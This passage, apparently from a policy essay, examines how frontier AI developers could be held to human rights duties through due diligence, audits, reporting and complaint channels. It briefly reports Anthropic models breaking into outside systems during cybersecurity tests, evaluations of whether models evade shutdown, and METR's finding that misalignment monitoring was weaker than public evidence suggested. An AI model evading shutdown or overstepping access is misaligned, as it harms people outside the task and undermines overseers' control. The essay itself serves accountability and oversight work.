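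| State laws | Large frontier developers | People and property, against catastrophe |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Due diligence directive | Very large companies | Human rights and the environment, mainly in supply chains |

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The Charter does not let people bring a direct claim against every private business decision that affects them.

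Some legal duties to protect human rights do apply to AI developers. The ban on sexual images without consent applies to them, as does the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers any organisation that decides how and why to use personal data. Italy's privacy regulator enforced the regulation in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month.

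Developers have legal duties about particular rights, especially privacy, but they mostly lack a general duty to find out which rights their models harm and to act on what they find. Part of the reason is that a catastrophe usually has an identifiable source in the model, while discrimination depends on how someone uses it. Legislators can defend placing the duty to address discrimination on the deployer, which knows its own applicants. But a deployer such as a supermarket cannot correct a bias in the model's weights, and it may not know which model its vendor uses.

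### The case for mandatory rights due diligence

Suppose 1,000 vendors build hiring tools on the same model, and each spends €20,000 checking whether the model scores mothers lower. Together they spend €20 million, and each can do little about a fault except change its instructions to the model. The developer could run a check ten times as thorough for €200,000 and retrain the model. A law that puts the whole duty on vendors and deployers makes many companies pay for the same test and places no duty on the company best able to fix the fault.

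A legal duty would also help developers that already do this work. If one company delays a release for a month to fix a bias and its competitor does not, the careful company loses sales. A law that applies to both removes much of that disadvantage.

Customers are unlikely to force the change themselves. Marciniak argues that the risk to human rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and people cannot get them reviewed. The mother's case has all four features. She needs work, a few models underlie most hiring tools, nobody explains her score, and she cannot reach the developer.

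France has had a similar law since 2017, which requires its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing human rights abuses. In the first judgment on the quality of such a plan, in December 2023, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its assessment of risks and its checks on suppliers, but declined to order the specific measures a trade union wanted. Courts can therefore make a company look properly for harm, but the case took a long time and did not settle what the company should do about the harm it found.

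### The case against it

Critics of such a law can point out that a company can complete the due diligence process without helping anyone. A developer with a large legal department could produce 300 pages a year on human rights without changing its model, while a small competitor might have to hire consultants to write a report that nobody reads. A revenue threshold would protect small companies, but it would not make large companies' reports more honest.

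A broad duty may also leave the developer of a general-purpose model unsure whether it has broken the law until someone finds a harmful use that it arguably should have foreseen. The developer might respond by blocking too much, which would restrict other people's rights. If it could be fined for any harm in hiring, the easiest course would be to forbid all hiring uses, including a charity's tool for helping disabled people write CVs. If it could be fined for defamation, it might stop answering questions about politicians.

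Another danger is giving governments more power over what models can say. An official could describe an unwelcome answer as a failure to respect someone's dignity or reputation. After the secret requests and sudden orders of 2026, developers have good reason to worry about this. Any such law would need an independent regulator, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal to a court, as a safety law does.

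These objections are much stronger against a general duty to respect all rights than against a narrower one. A legislature could start with uses that the AI Act already classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and asylum decisions. Before releasing a model that customers may use for these purposes, a large developer would test it for discrimination, publish the results and give them to the vendors. If the developer later received credible evidence of serious harm, it would have 30 days to correct the fault, restrict the use or explain in writing why it would do neither. The regulator could fine the developer for missing a step, but not for failing to predict every misuse.

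Such a duty would have helped the mother who applied to the supermarket, because career gaps are an obvious thing to test. It would not cover a use missing from the list, such as a companion app that encourages teenagers to hurt themselves. To cover harms like that, the legislature would have to accept the uncertainty of a broader duty or update the list quickly as complaints came in.

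## What an audit can verify

A developer could report that it had tested its model for bias in hiring and that it could halt the model within five minutes. A regulator would want someone outside the company to check each claim before relying on it. Outsiders can do several kinds of checks, and a company benefits if readers mistake a weak check for a strong one.

### Evaluations, audits, opinions and certificates

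An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. An *audit* compares a company's conduct or claims with stated criteria.

An *assurance opinion* is a signed statement about how far readers can rely on something a company has said. Accountants give "reasonable" assurance when they have done enough work to conclude that the claim is fair, and "limited" assurance when they have done less and conclude only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

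A *certificate* states that a company met a standard, usually for a fixed period. It normally leaves out what the certifier looked at and how narrowly the company passed.

For a developer's shutdown system, the four checks would establish different things:

| Check | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Whether the model tries to evade a shutdown |
| Audit | Whether the company ran the required drills and met the time limit |
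| Assurance opinion | Whether readers can rely on the stopping time the company publishes |
| Certificate | That the company met a shutdown standard when the certifier last checked |

A good evaluation of a model can't replace an audit of its developer, because the model might never resist a shutdown while the developer skips every shutdown drill. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* uses "AI assurance" for any independent process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is, so a reader can't tell from that term alone whether an evaluation or an audit took place.

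A company's self-assessment is not one of the four, but they often start from it. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, points out that a company has the best access to the relevant material.

### Criteria, access, independence and consequences

An audit needs criteria definite enough for two competent auditors to reach the same answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing frontier developers is premature because these criteria are missing. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could show to be false. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model was trained to do well on it.

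Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly meets this objection because it presents its argument as numbered claims. One of them is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". An auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran the tests it cites for this claim, but would have nothing to check "very unlikely" against.

The auditor also needs access to the systems, records and staff that could prove the company wrong. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

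An auditor is independent if it neither gains nor loses from what it finds. A fee is the most obvious threat, but the hope of a job at the company or of an invitation to return next year can also compromise independence.

Finally, a bad finding must have consequences, such as a repair, a fine or a delayed release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations inside developers may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

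### Two duties an auditor could check

The halt duty sketched earlier, under which a developer must be able to stop a model's output within five minutes of an order, converts easily into criteria:

| Criterion | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| A register lists every running job | The register, compared with the data centre's own records of which chips were busy |
| A named officer can order a stop at any hour | Rotas, the officer's written authority, and an unannounced call at night |
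| Output stops within five minutes | Time-stamped logs from drills on jobs that the auditor picks |
| The developer repairs any failure | Fault reports and a repeat drill |

The narrow rights duty proposed earlier, to test hiring models for discrimination and respond to credible evidence of harm within 30 days, is harder to check:

| Criterion | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The developer compared scores for CVs that differ only in a career gap | The test CVs, the raw scores, and the dates of the test and the release |
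| It gave the results to vendors | The messages it sent, and confirmation from a sample of vendors |
| It corrected, restricted or explained within 30 days | The complaint log, plus complaints that the auditor collects from unions and advice charities |
| The correction worked | A repeat test with CVs the developer has not seen |

A developer that passes every check in the first table can very probably stop its models. Passing every check in the second table shows that the developer followed a sensible procedure, but the supermarket's software may still be rejecting mothers because of the vendor's instructions or the supermarket's cut-off.

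The auditor also has to decide how large a gap in scores counts as a failure. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* describes this as a normative question for the law and norms of each field, and says that standards may arrive late. Until they do, evaluators will have to earn trust by defending their own criteria and methods.

### How many drills are enough

An auditor can't halt every job, so it has to take a sample. If the shutdown fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 5% and 59 drills, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if all 59 drills succeed, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 drills the chance is 5.1%, so 59 is the minimum for that level of confidence.

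Supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate takes 299 drills without a failure, because the chance of that result at a true failure rate of 1% is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Supporting a 5% limit takes 59 drills without a failure, or 93 if the auditor decides beforehand to tolerate one failure.

Drills suit this method well because each has a clear result, the developer can repeat them easily, and the auditor can pick jobs at random from the register. One drill every three months would take almost 15 years to reach 59, so the auditor should halt many jobs on each visit. It should also spread them across data centres, since jobs in one building may share a fault. Even then, allowing 5% of emergency stops to fail is a poor standard.

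Drills that begin with an order to stop also leave out the decision to give that order. At OpenAI in September, that decision came hours after the alert. An auditor could test this step by staging a false alert without warning and timing how long people take to act.

### Why random samples miss harms to rights

Suppose 2% of a supermarket's applicants are mothers returning from a career break, and its software wrongly rejects a fifth of them and nobody else. The software therefore wrongly rejects 0.4% of all applicants. An auditor who checks 299 applications at random has about a 30% chance of finding no wrongful rejections. If that happened, the auditor would report, with 95% confidence, that the overall rate is below 1%. That would be correct, but it would not reveal that the software wrongly rejects a fifth of the mothers.

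A random sample of 59 mothers would almost certainly expose the problem. But the auditor would have to think of checking mothers in advance, and the vendor may not record which applicants are mothers. Someone would also have to judge whether each rejected applicant was qualified, which takes longer than reading a stopwatch and leaves more room for disagreement. Even proof that the failure rate is at most 1% may not be enough. That rate could be tolerable for a fault in a machine that has a backup, but not for a system that helps decide who goes to prison.

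An auditor can sample only from the records it knows about. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August, while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

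Preparing for an outside check exposed a gap in the company's own investigation. Random sampling would probably not have helped. If the first three incidents took up one transcript each, a sample of 299 from the 141,000 would have had about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. For harms this rare, an auditor does better to test the company's search, for instance by planting known incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds.

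### The Global Network Initiative's assessments

For more than a decade, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) has had outsiders assess its member companies on free expression and privacy. Google and Microsoft were founding members. Each company hires a GNI-accredited assessor, who reviews its policies and procedures, then examines how it handled particular cases, such as a government's demand for a user's messages. The assessor reports to GNI's board, which includes representatives of companies and civil society groups, academics and investors. The board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to implement GNI's principles and improving over time, and GNI publishes a summary.

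The case reviews are the best part of this design because they check what a company did in particular cases, and a company whose policy looks excellent may not have followed it. The board's civil society members can also question companies in private about things the companies would not publish.

However, the criterion is generous, since a company can make a good-faith effort and still hand over a dissident's messages. In the 2018–2019 round, GNI's board found that all 11 companies had met the standard. Assessors also see only what a company can and will show them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, left GNI in October 2013, after disclosures about US National Security Agency surveillance. It had lost confidence that member companies could speak freely about their systems while under government secrecy orders. Assessors cannot review cases that a company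 is forbidden to mention, and those may be the most important ones for privacy.

Still, unlike most AI evaluation, GNI's approach gives people outside the industry a role in setting the criteria. According to GNI director Pielemeier, the MAP-AI letter argues that assessments work better when companies, civil society, academics and technical experts develop the framework together.

### The factory that passed

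Factory auditing is a much older industry, and one of its worst failures involved the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, where a fire killed more than 250 people on 11 September 2012. Many could not escape because exits were locked and windows were barred. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, so the certifier could not have prevented the fire from starting, but checking the exits is a basic part of any safety inspection.

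Under SA8000 the factory pays for its own certification, and a certifier that fails too many factories will lose customers to one that fails fewer. RINA, whose name was on the certificate, had also left the inspection to a Pakistani firm and had not seen the building. Buyers learned from the certificate that the factory had passed, but not the details that might have made them ask about the doors.

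The workers knew whether the exits opened, but they had no part in the decision. They did not choose the auditor, and nobody had to show them its report. Auditors in such schemes do interview workers, but usually inside the factory, where workers can lose their jobs for complaining.

Most of this changed in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Clothing brands and unions signed a binding agreement, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Brands paid for the inspections, but unions had an equal say in running them. The Accord published its engineers' reports, and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. So factory auditing can work when the people at risk help to control it and factories lose customers if they don't fix the problems it finds.

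An AI audit could easily resemble the one in Karachi. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, who would read policies and test results but not speak to the people whose job applications the model marked down. These people are harder to find than factory workers because they may not know that the model exists. An auditor would have to reach them through unions, job centres or the vendors' customers.

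### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It covers the part of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review and did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

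Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance would not carry over to a more capable model. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

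Some of the examples that shaped METR's opinion appeared in the internal report but not in the published one. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was useful, but it was not an audit in the strict sense, because METR had no agreed threshold for "low" risk and did not examine the records behind Anthropic's statements.

METR has since had much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

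Two publications followed on 5 November. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The threshold finding comes closer to an audit because it compares the company with a standard it had set for itself.

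In the other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The public got a better-informed opinion in November than in October, but saw less of the evidence behind it. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, which let readers see how much they were taking on trust.

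### What the two letters on evaluators demand

The signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) want every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, on five conditions:

- *Independence.* Developers should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
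- *Several evaluators.* Developers should bring in more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- *Transparency.* Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak directly to the board. Any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
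- *Protection from retaliation.* An unflattering conclusion should not lead to a lawsuit or the loss of funding.
- *Access.* Evaluators should see what senior employees doing the same work can see, except for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

METR's October review would not have met these conditions, because Anthropic could have vetoed it. The access in November was much closer to what the signatories want. The redactions are harder to assess, because outsiders cannot judge whether the missing evidence was critical.

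Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations developed *Trust Needs Evidence*, which sets out principles for independent evaluation. Pielemeier reports that its signatories want shared standards so that results are comparable across countries. This fills a gap in the other letter, *Minimum Conditions*, which deals mostly with the evaluator's position and gives no criteria for judging a developer. The title of a 2026 Brookings article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, makes the same point. *Minimum Conditions* also does not require a developer to take any particular action after a bad finding.

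Critics doubt that today's evaluators are independent enough. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed connections that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

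*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations, many of which depend on donors close to the industry and employ people who used to work in it. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, the forum's own standard for independence. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

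A longer form and a waiting period would easily close most of these gaps. The hope of future access is harder to deal with, because an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it has resisted this pressure. According to METR (2026), it also found in May that the evidence in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research. But few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked at a developer. A rule that excluded them all would produce independent auditors who are easy to mislead.

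### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to check its compliance with the state's requirements for safety frameworks, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and neither side may have a financial interest in the other (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

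Audit criteria come largely from the developers themselves. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the purpose of audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards on catastrophic risk. An auditor can count shutdown drills if a company's framework commits it to one every quarter, but can verify almost nothing if the company commits only to "consider appropriate measures". The audit doesn't cover discrimination in hiring unless the company includes it in its framework. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns of this kind of result, in which assessments neglect the harms that most affect people or protect companies more than the public.

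Accepted auditing standards cover how to gather evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but not yet what counts as adequate containment of an AI agent. The first auditors will have to work that out with the companies they audit.

The ban on financial interests presumably does not cover the auditor's fee, since the developer has to hire the auditor. That leaves auditors with the same incentive that certifiers had in Karachi. Illinois could weaken this incentive by assigning auditors and billing developers, or by preventing a developer from replacing its auditor for several years.

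The consequences are also limited because only the attorney general can enforce the law. It expressly rules out private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so someone harmed after a failed audit could not sue under it. Still, developers will have to pay an outside auditor every year to report any failure to follow their own frameworks, which neither California nor New York requires.

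### Security and trade secrets

Developers object, with some reason, that auditors are a security risk and may leak trade secrets. Giving six evaluators nearly full access creates six more accounts for a spy to break into, and an evaluator who works at several companies could carry ideas between them, even unintentionally. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason should matter to people who want AI development to slow down, because publishing a faster way to do AI research could speed up the least careful company.

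The objections to publishing evidence are much stronger than the objections to showing it to an auditor. Evaluators can work on company hardware, as METR's staff do, with logs of what they open. Large developers already trust many of their own employees with the same material.

Publishing some results is much less risky than publishing others. A company may have good reason to keep secret how fast its research is accelerating. But whether it can stop a job within five minutes, or whether its model scores mothers lower, reveals almost nothing about how to build a better model. If a developer withheld those results, the most likely reason would be embarrassment. METR's pilot assessment in February and March, which covered misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also suggests that heavy redaction is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to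 March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

The company that benefits from a redaction usually decides whether to make it. An independent reviewer with security clearance could instead decide disputed cases and set a date for releasing each passage, since a research secret that is valuable today may be common knowledge in a year. The EU could build this into its rules. Its AI Office, which can already demand employee-level access, is asking experts to advise on evaluators who work inside companies, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

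## Reporting, complaints and remedy

An auditor may see a developer's internal records, but the people a model affects have to rely on what the developer publishes. If the model harms them, they also need somewhere to complain and a way to have the harm put right.

### What a human rights report should contain

Under Principle 21 of the United Nations Guiding Principles, a company should be ready to explain how it deals with its effects on people's rights, especially when those people raise concerns. If its business carries a risk of severe harm, it should report formally. The report should give readers enough information to judge whether the company responded adequately to a particular harm. The company may leave out details that would endanger someone or reveal legitimate commercial secrets.

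The *UNGP Reporting Framework* (2017) gives companies an outline for reporting on human rights. A company describes its human rights governance, names its "salient" issues (the rights it could harm most severely), explains how it chose them, and reports how it manages each one.

Frontier developers mostly publish safety frameworks and technical reports (often called system cards) on a model's abilities and test results. A human rights report starts from the people the model might harm, rather than from the model itself as these documents do. In the case of the mother who applied to the supermarket, a system card might give the model's score on a standard bias test, and a safety framework would probably contain nothing relevant. A human rights report would identify people returning from career breaks as a group at risk from hiring tools. It would also record how many complaints the developer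 had received, what the developer had changed, and whether the gap in scores had closed.

Very little information of this kind is public. The non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 providers of general-purpose models in 2026. According to *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026), people now know more than ever about how others use these models, but not how often harms and serious incidents occur.

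Compulsory disclosure could lead companies to stop looking for problems they would have to publish. Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi made a similar point about due diligence, according to Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025), suggesting that companies may assess themselves more honestly when finding a problem does not automatically bring a penalty. This is a good reason to punish companies for failing to look or report, and to be more lenient about what they find.

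### What each developer publishes

The older technology companies have the most to show, because they adopted human rights policies after earlier disputes over censorship and surveillance.

| Developer | Main publications on human rights | Hiroshima report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A policy based on the Guiding Principles | Probably |
| Microsoft | A human rights statement and regular reports | Yes |
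| Meta | A human rights policy and regular reports | No |
| OpenAI | Rules for its models that mention human rights | Yes |
| Anthropic | Rules for its models that have drawn on the Universal Declaration | Yes |
| xAI | No dedicated policy that is easy to find | No |
| Mistral | No dedicated policy that is easy to find | No |

In the session covered by Digital Watch, Google's Alexandria Walden said that the company's board reviews human rights risks and that its AI principles build on its older human rights commitments. She added that Google does not do this perfectly.

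OpenAI and Anthropic address human rights mainly in the documents that describe how their models should behave. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec called human rights "paramount" and ruled out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance. Anthropic based parts of Claude's 2023 constitution, a list of principles used in training, on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such rules can improve a model's answers, but they do not identify the people a company's business puts at risk. Neither company appears to publish a regular human rights report.

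A company's safety grade is not a reliable indicator of how much it discloses about human rights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment and gives xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek failing grades overall. The reviewers also note that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. A report that followed Principle 21 would explain how each company had assessed the risks to civilians before making that change.

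### The Hiroshima reports

The closest thing to a common reporting standard is the voluntary framework that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Its first version had 39 questions. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* mentions human rights only once, in a list of things that a company's public documents might cover, and has no question about human oversight or remedy.

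In May 2026 the OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which relies much more on tick-boxes than the first version. One box is for companies that carry out "impact assessments such as personal data protection assessment and fundamental rights impact assessments". A company that assesses only privacy can tick it, because the same box covers both. Another box is for companies whose public documents summarise evaluations of social risks, with human rights among the examples.

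The questions on oversight are better. Companies that build AI agents say whether people must approve sensitive actions and whether anyone can interrupt an agent or withdraw its permissions. They also answer open-ended questions about who can authorize a model's deployment and who is ultimately accountable for decisions about risk. An honest answer would show whether a safety lead can delay a release or only object to it. On incidents, however, companies explain how they record and follow up reports, but they are not asked what the people harmed received.

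By the end of November, the OECD had published 35 reports from the 2026 round. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Canada's Cohere and a Korean preparatory school had all reported, and Google probably had too. Meta, xAI, Mistral and Amazon had not, although Mistral and Amazon were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to report, according to the OECD (2026).

The answers are hard to compare. In the first round, Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60, according to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of the first 24 organisations described company-wide practices, while ten mixed these with details of particular models. Organisations also did not know whom they were writing for. Still, larger developers had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society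 as a whole, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025).

The OECD checks that a company has answered every question, but not whether the answers are true. The *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* allows the OECD to remove a company from its list for giving inaccurate answers or acting contrary to its report, but someone would first have to discover the discrepancy. A report is therefore most useful to a journalist or employee who already has other evidence about the company.

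### The March 2026 survey

Companies that use AI disclose even less about oversight. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies, and 12.4% of them reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. The UN Global Compact's *Responsible AI Navigator* gives the figure as 13%.

Few of these companies are AI developers. The sample spans 11 sectors, including energy, property and utilities, and only 355 companies are in information technology. The team gave more weight to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, then favoured companies with large workforces and high market values. The sample includes 1,279 companies from Asia, 676 from Europe outside the UK, and 600 from North America.

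A language model read each company's public documents and recorded only explicit statements. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their entries. The survey therefore measures what companies disclose, and some of the other 87.6% may have an unpublished oversight policy. Summaries of the survey often omit this distinction. The UN Global Compact writes that only 13% "have" such a policy, and Thomson Reuters writes that 72% of companies "conduct" no AI impact assessments. The survey found only that those 72% did not report any.

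Comparisons within the survey are more reliable, since all its figures share this weakness. While 40% of the companies reported that their board or a committee oversees AI, only 7% reported human rights impact assessments and 2.3% a way for employees to complain about AI. Of the 836 companies that reported any impact assessment, about 240 also reported a policy on human oversight. The rest may know where their systems could do harm, but they have not said publicly who would intervene.

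### Whether a violation of rights is a reportable incident

Several rules now require or encourage developers to report serious incidents, with very different deadlines:

| Rule | Deadline | Main incidents covered |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and dangerous deception by a model |
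| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Deaths, serious damage, security breaches, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights |
| Paris Declaration | None | "Serious cyber and AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm |

Suppose a fault in a model leads hiring software to reject 100,000 qualified mothers, and each loses $20,000 in wages. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The developer would still not have to report it in California, because the definition covers damage to property, not lost wages, and only from certain causes, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. New York has a shorter reporting deadline, but the developer would not have to report the loss there either, because the state's definition is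 nearly the same.

The security contractor that ranks dissidents is an even clearer case. The model does what its customer wants, so nobody has lost control of it. Even if the police then beat the people it picked out, California's definition would probably not apply.

The EU's rules cover human rights harms better. Mass discrimination in hiring breaches EU equality law, and unlawful surveillance can breach data protection law, so both could count as serious incidents. A developer that signed the EU's code of practice would have 15 days to report them. But it has to know about the harm first, and profiling dissidents outside Europe may not break any EU law.

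The Paris Declaration, which the Netherlands and others signed at President Macron's meeting in November, is worded loosely enough that "serious harm" could include mass discrimination. But it sets no rules for reporting such harm, and its examples concern cyberattacks and loss of control.

A public database can use a wider definition of an incident because it does not rely on companies to report. The OECD's incident monitor, which draws on news reports, lets researchers find allegations such as those in a class action filed in California in May. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Data Sharing With Meta and Google* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of passing users' sensitive queries to Meta and Google without consent.

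### Testing OpenAI's complaint channels

Under Principle 29, a company should have its own complaints process for people it may harm, whether or not they are customers. A complaint need not allege a human rights violation, and the process should not stop anyone from going to court. OHCHR B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021) argues that a company process is often the quickest route to a remedy. Complaints can also reveal a pattern that the company's own tests missed.

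Users can report an answer in ChatGPT, and anyone can ask OpenAI to correct or delete personal data. A form on OpenAI's website also lets users in Australia complain that the company has broken the country's Online Safety Act.

The privacy route can fail, as one man's case shows. ChatGPT repeatedly gave a public figure the wrong date for his birthday, and OpenAI refused his request to correct it, according to the privacy group noyb. noyb complained to the Austrian regulator, as BusinessWorld reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*. The case moved to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed it as pending 19 months after filing.

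Principle 31 sets eight criteria for a complaints process, and OpenAI's channels meet few of them clearly:

| Criterion | What it requires | OpenAI's channels |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People trust the process, and neither side can interfere with it | OpenAI decides complaints about itself |
| Accessible | The people it is for know about it and can use it | The Australian form is only for users who live there |
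| Predictable | Clear steps, time limits and possible outcomes | EU law normally gives a company one month to answer a privacy request |
| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and advice they need | The Australian form asks them to name the law broken, if they can |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public can see results | OpenAI does not appear to publish how many rights complaints succeed |
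| Rights-compatible | Outcomes meet human rights standards | The birthday case suggests that some may not |
| Source of learning | The company uses complaints to prevent further harm | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Based on dialogue | The company consults users of the process and seeks agreement | An online form allows little dialogue |

The schoolteacher a chatbot falsely called a thief could try the privacy route even if she had never used ChatGPT. The supermarket's applicant could not realistically use any of these channels, because she would first have to find out whose model had scored her.

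Developers would find it easiest to improve on the first criterion. Under the Guiding Principles, an independent third party should decide any complaint that needs a ruling. Meta already has a version of this for its social networks, where an outside Oversight Board can overturn its decisions to remove posts. A frontier developer could give an outside ombudsman similar power over refused corrections and account bans.

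### National Contact Points

Each government that has signed up to the OECD's standards for multinational companies must run a National Contact Point. Anyone with a legitimate interest can complain to it that a company has not followed the standards. The contact point usually offers mediation and then publishes a statement. It cannot order a company to pay or to change a model, but the process costs far less than a lawsuit and covers conduct that is not illegal.

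No complaint about a frontier model appears to have reached a contact point. The closest case is from December 2021, when Rohingya refugee groups complained about the role of Meta's social network, Facebook, in spreading hatred in Myanmar. Meta now also trains large AI models.

This may change now that the OECD has published due diligence guidance for AI. A union could complain, for example, that a developer never tested its model for a well-known hiring bias, and cite the OECD's list of high-risk uses. The developer could refuse to take part in the complaint process, but it would then risk a critical public statement from a government office.

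### What courts have offered

Few people have won anything in court for harm from a model's answers. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and Walters could not show any damage.

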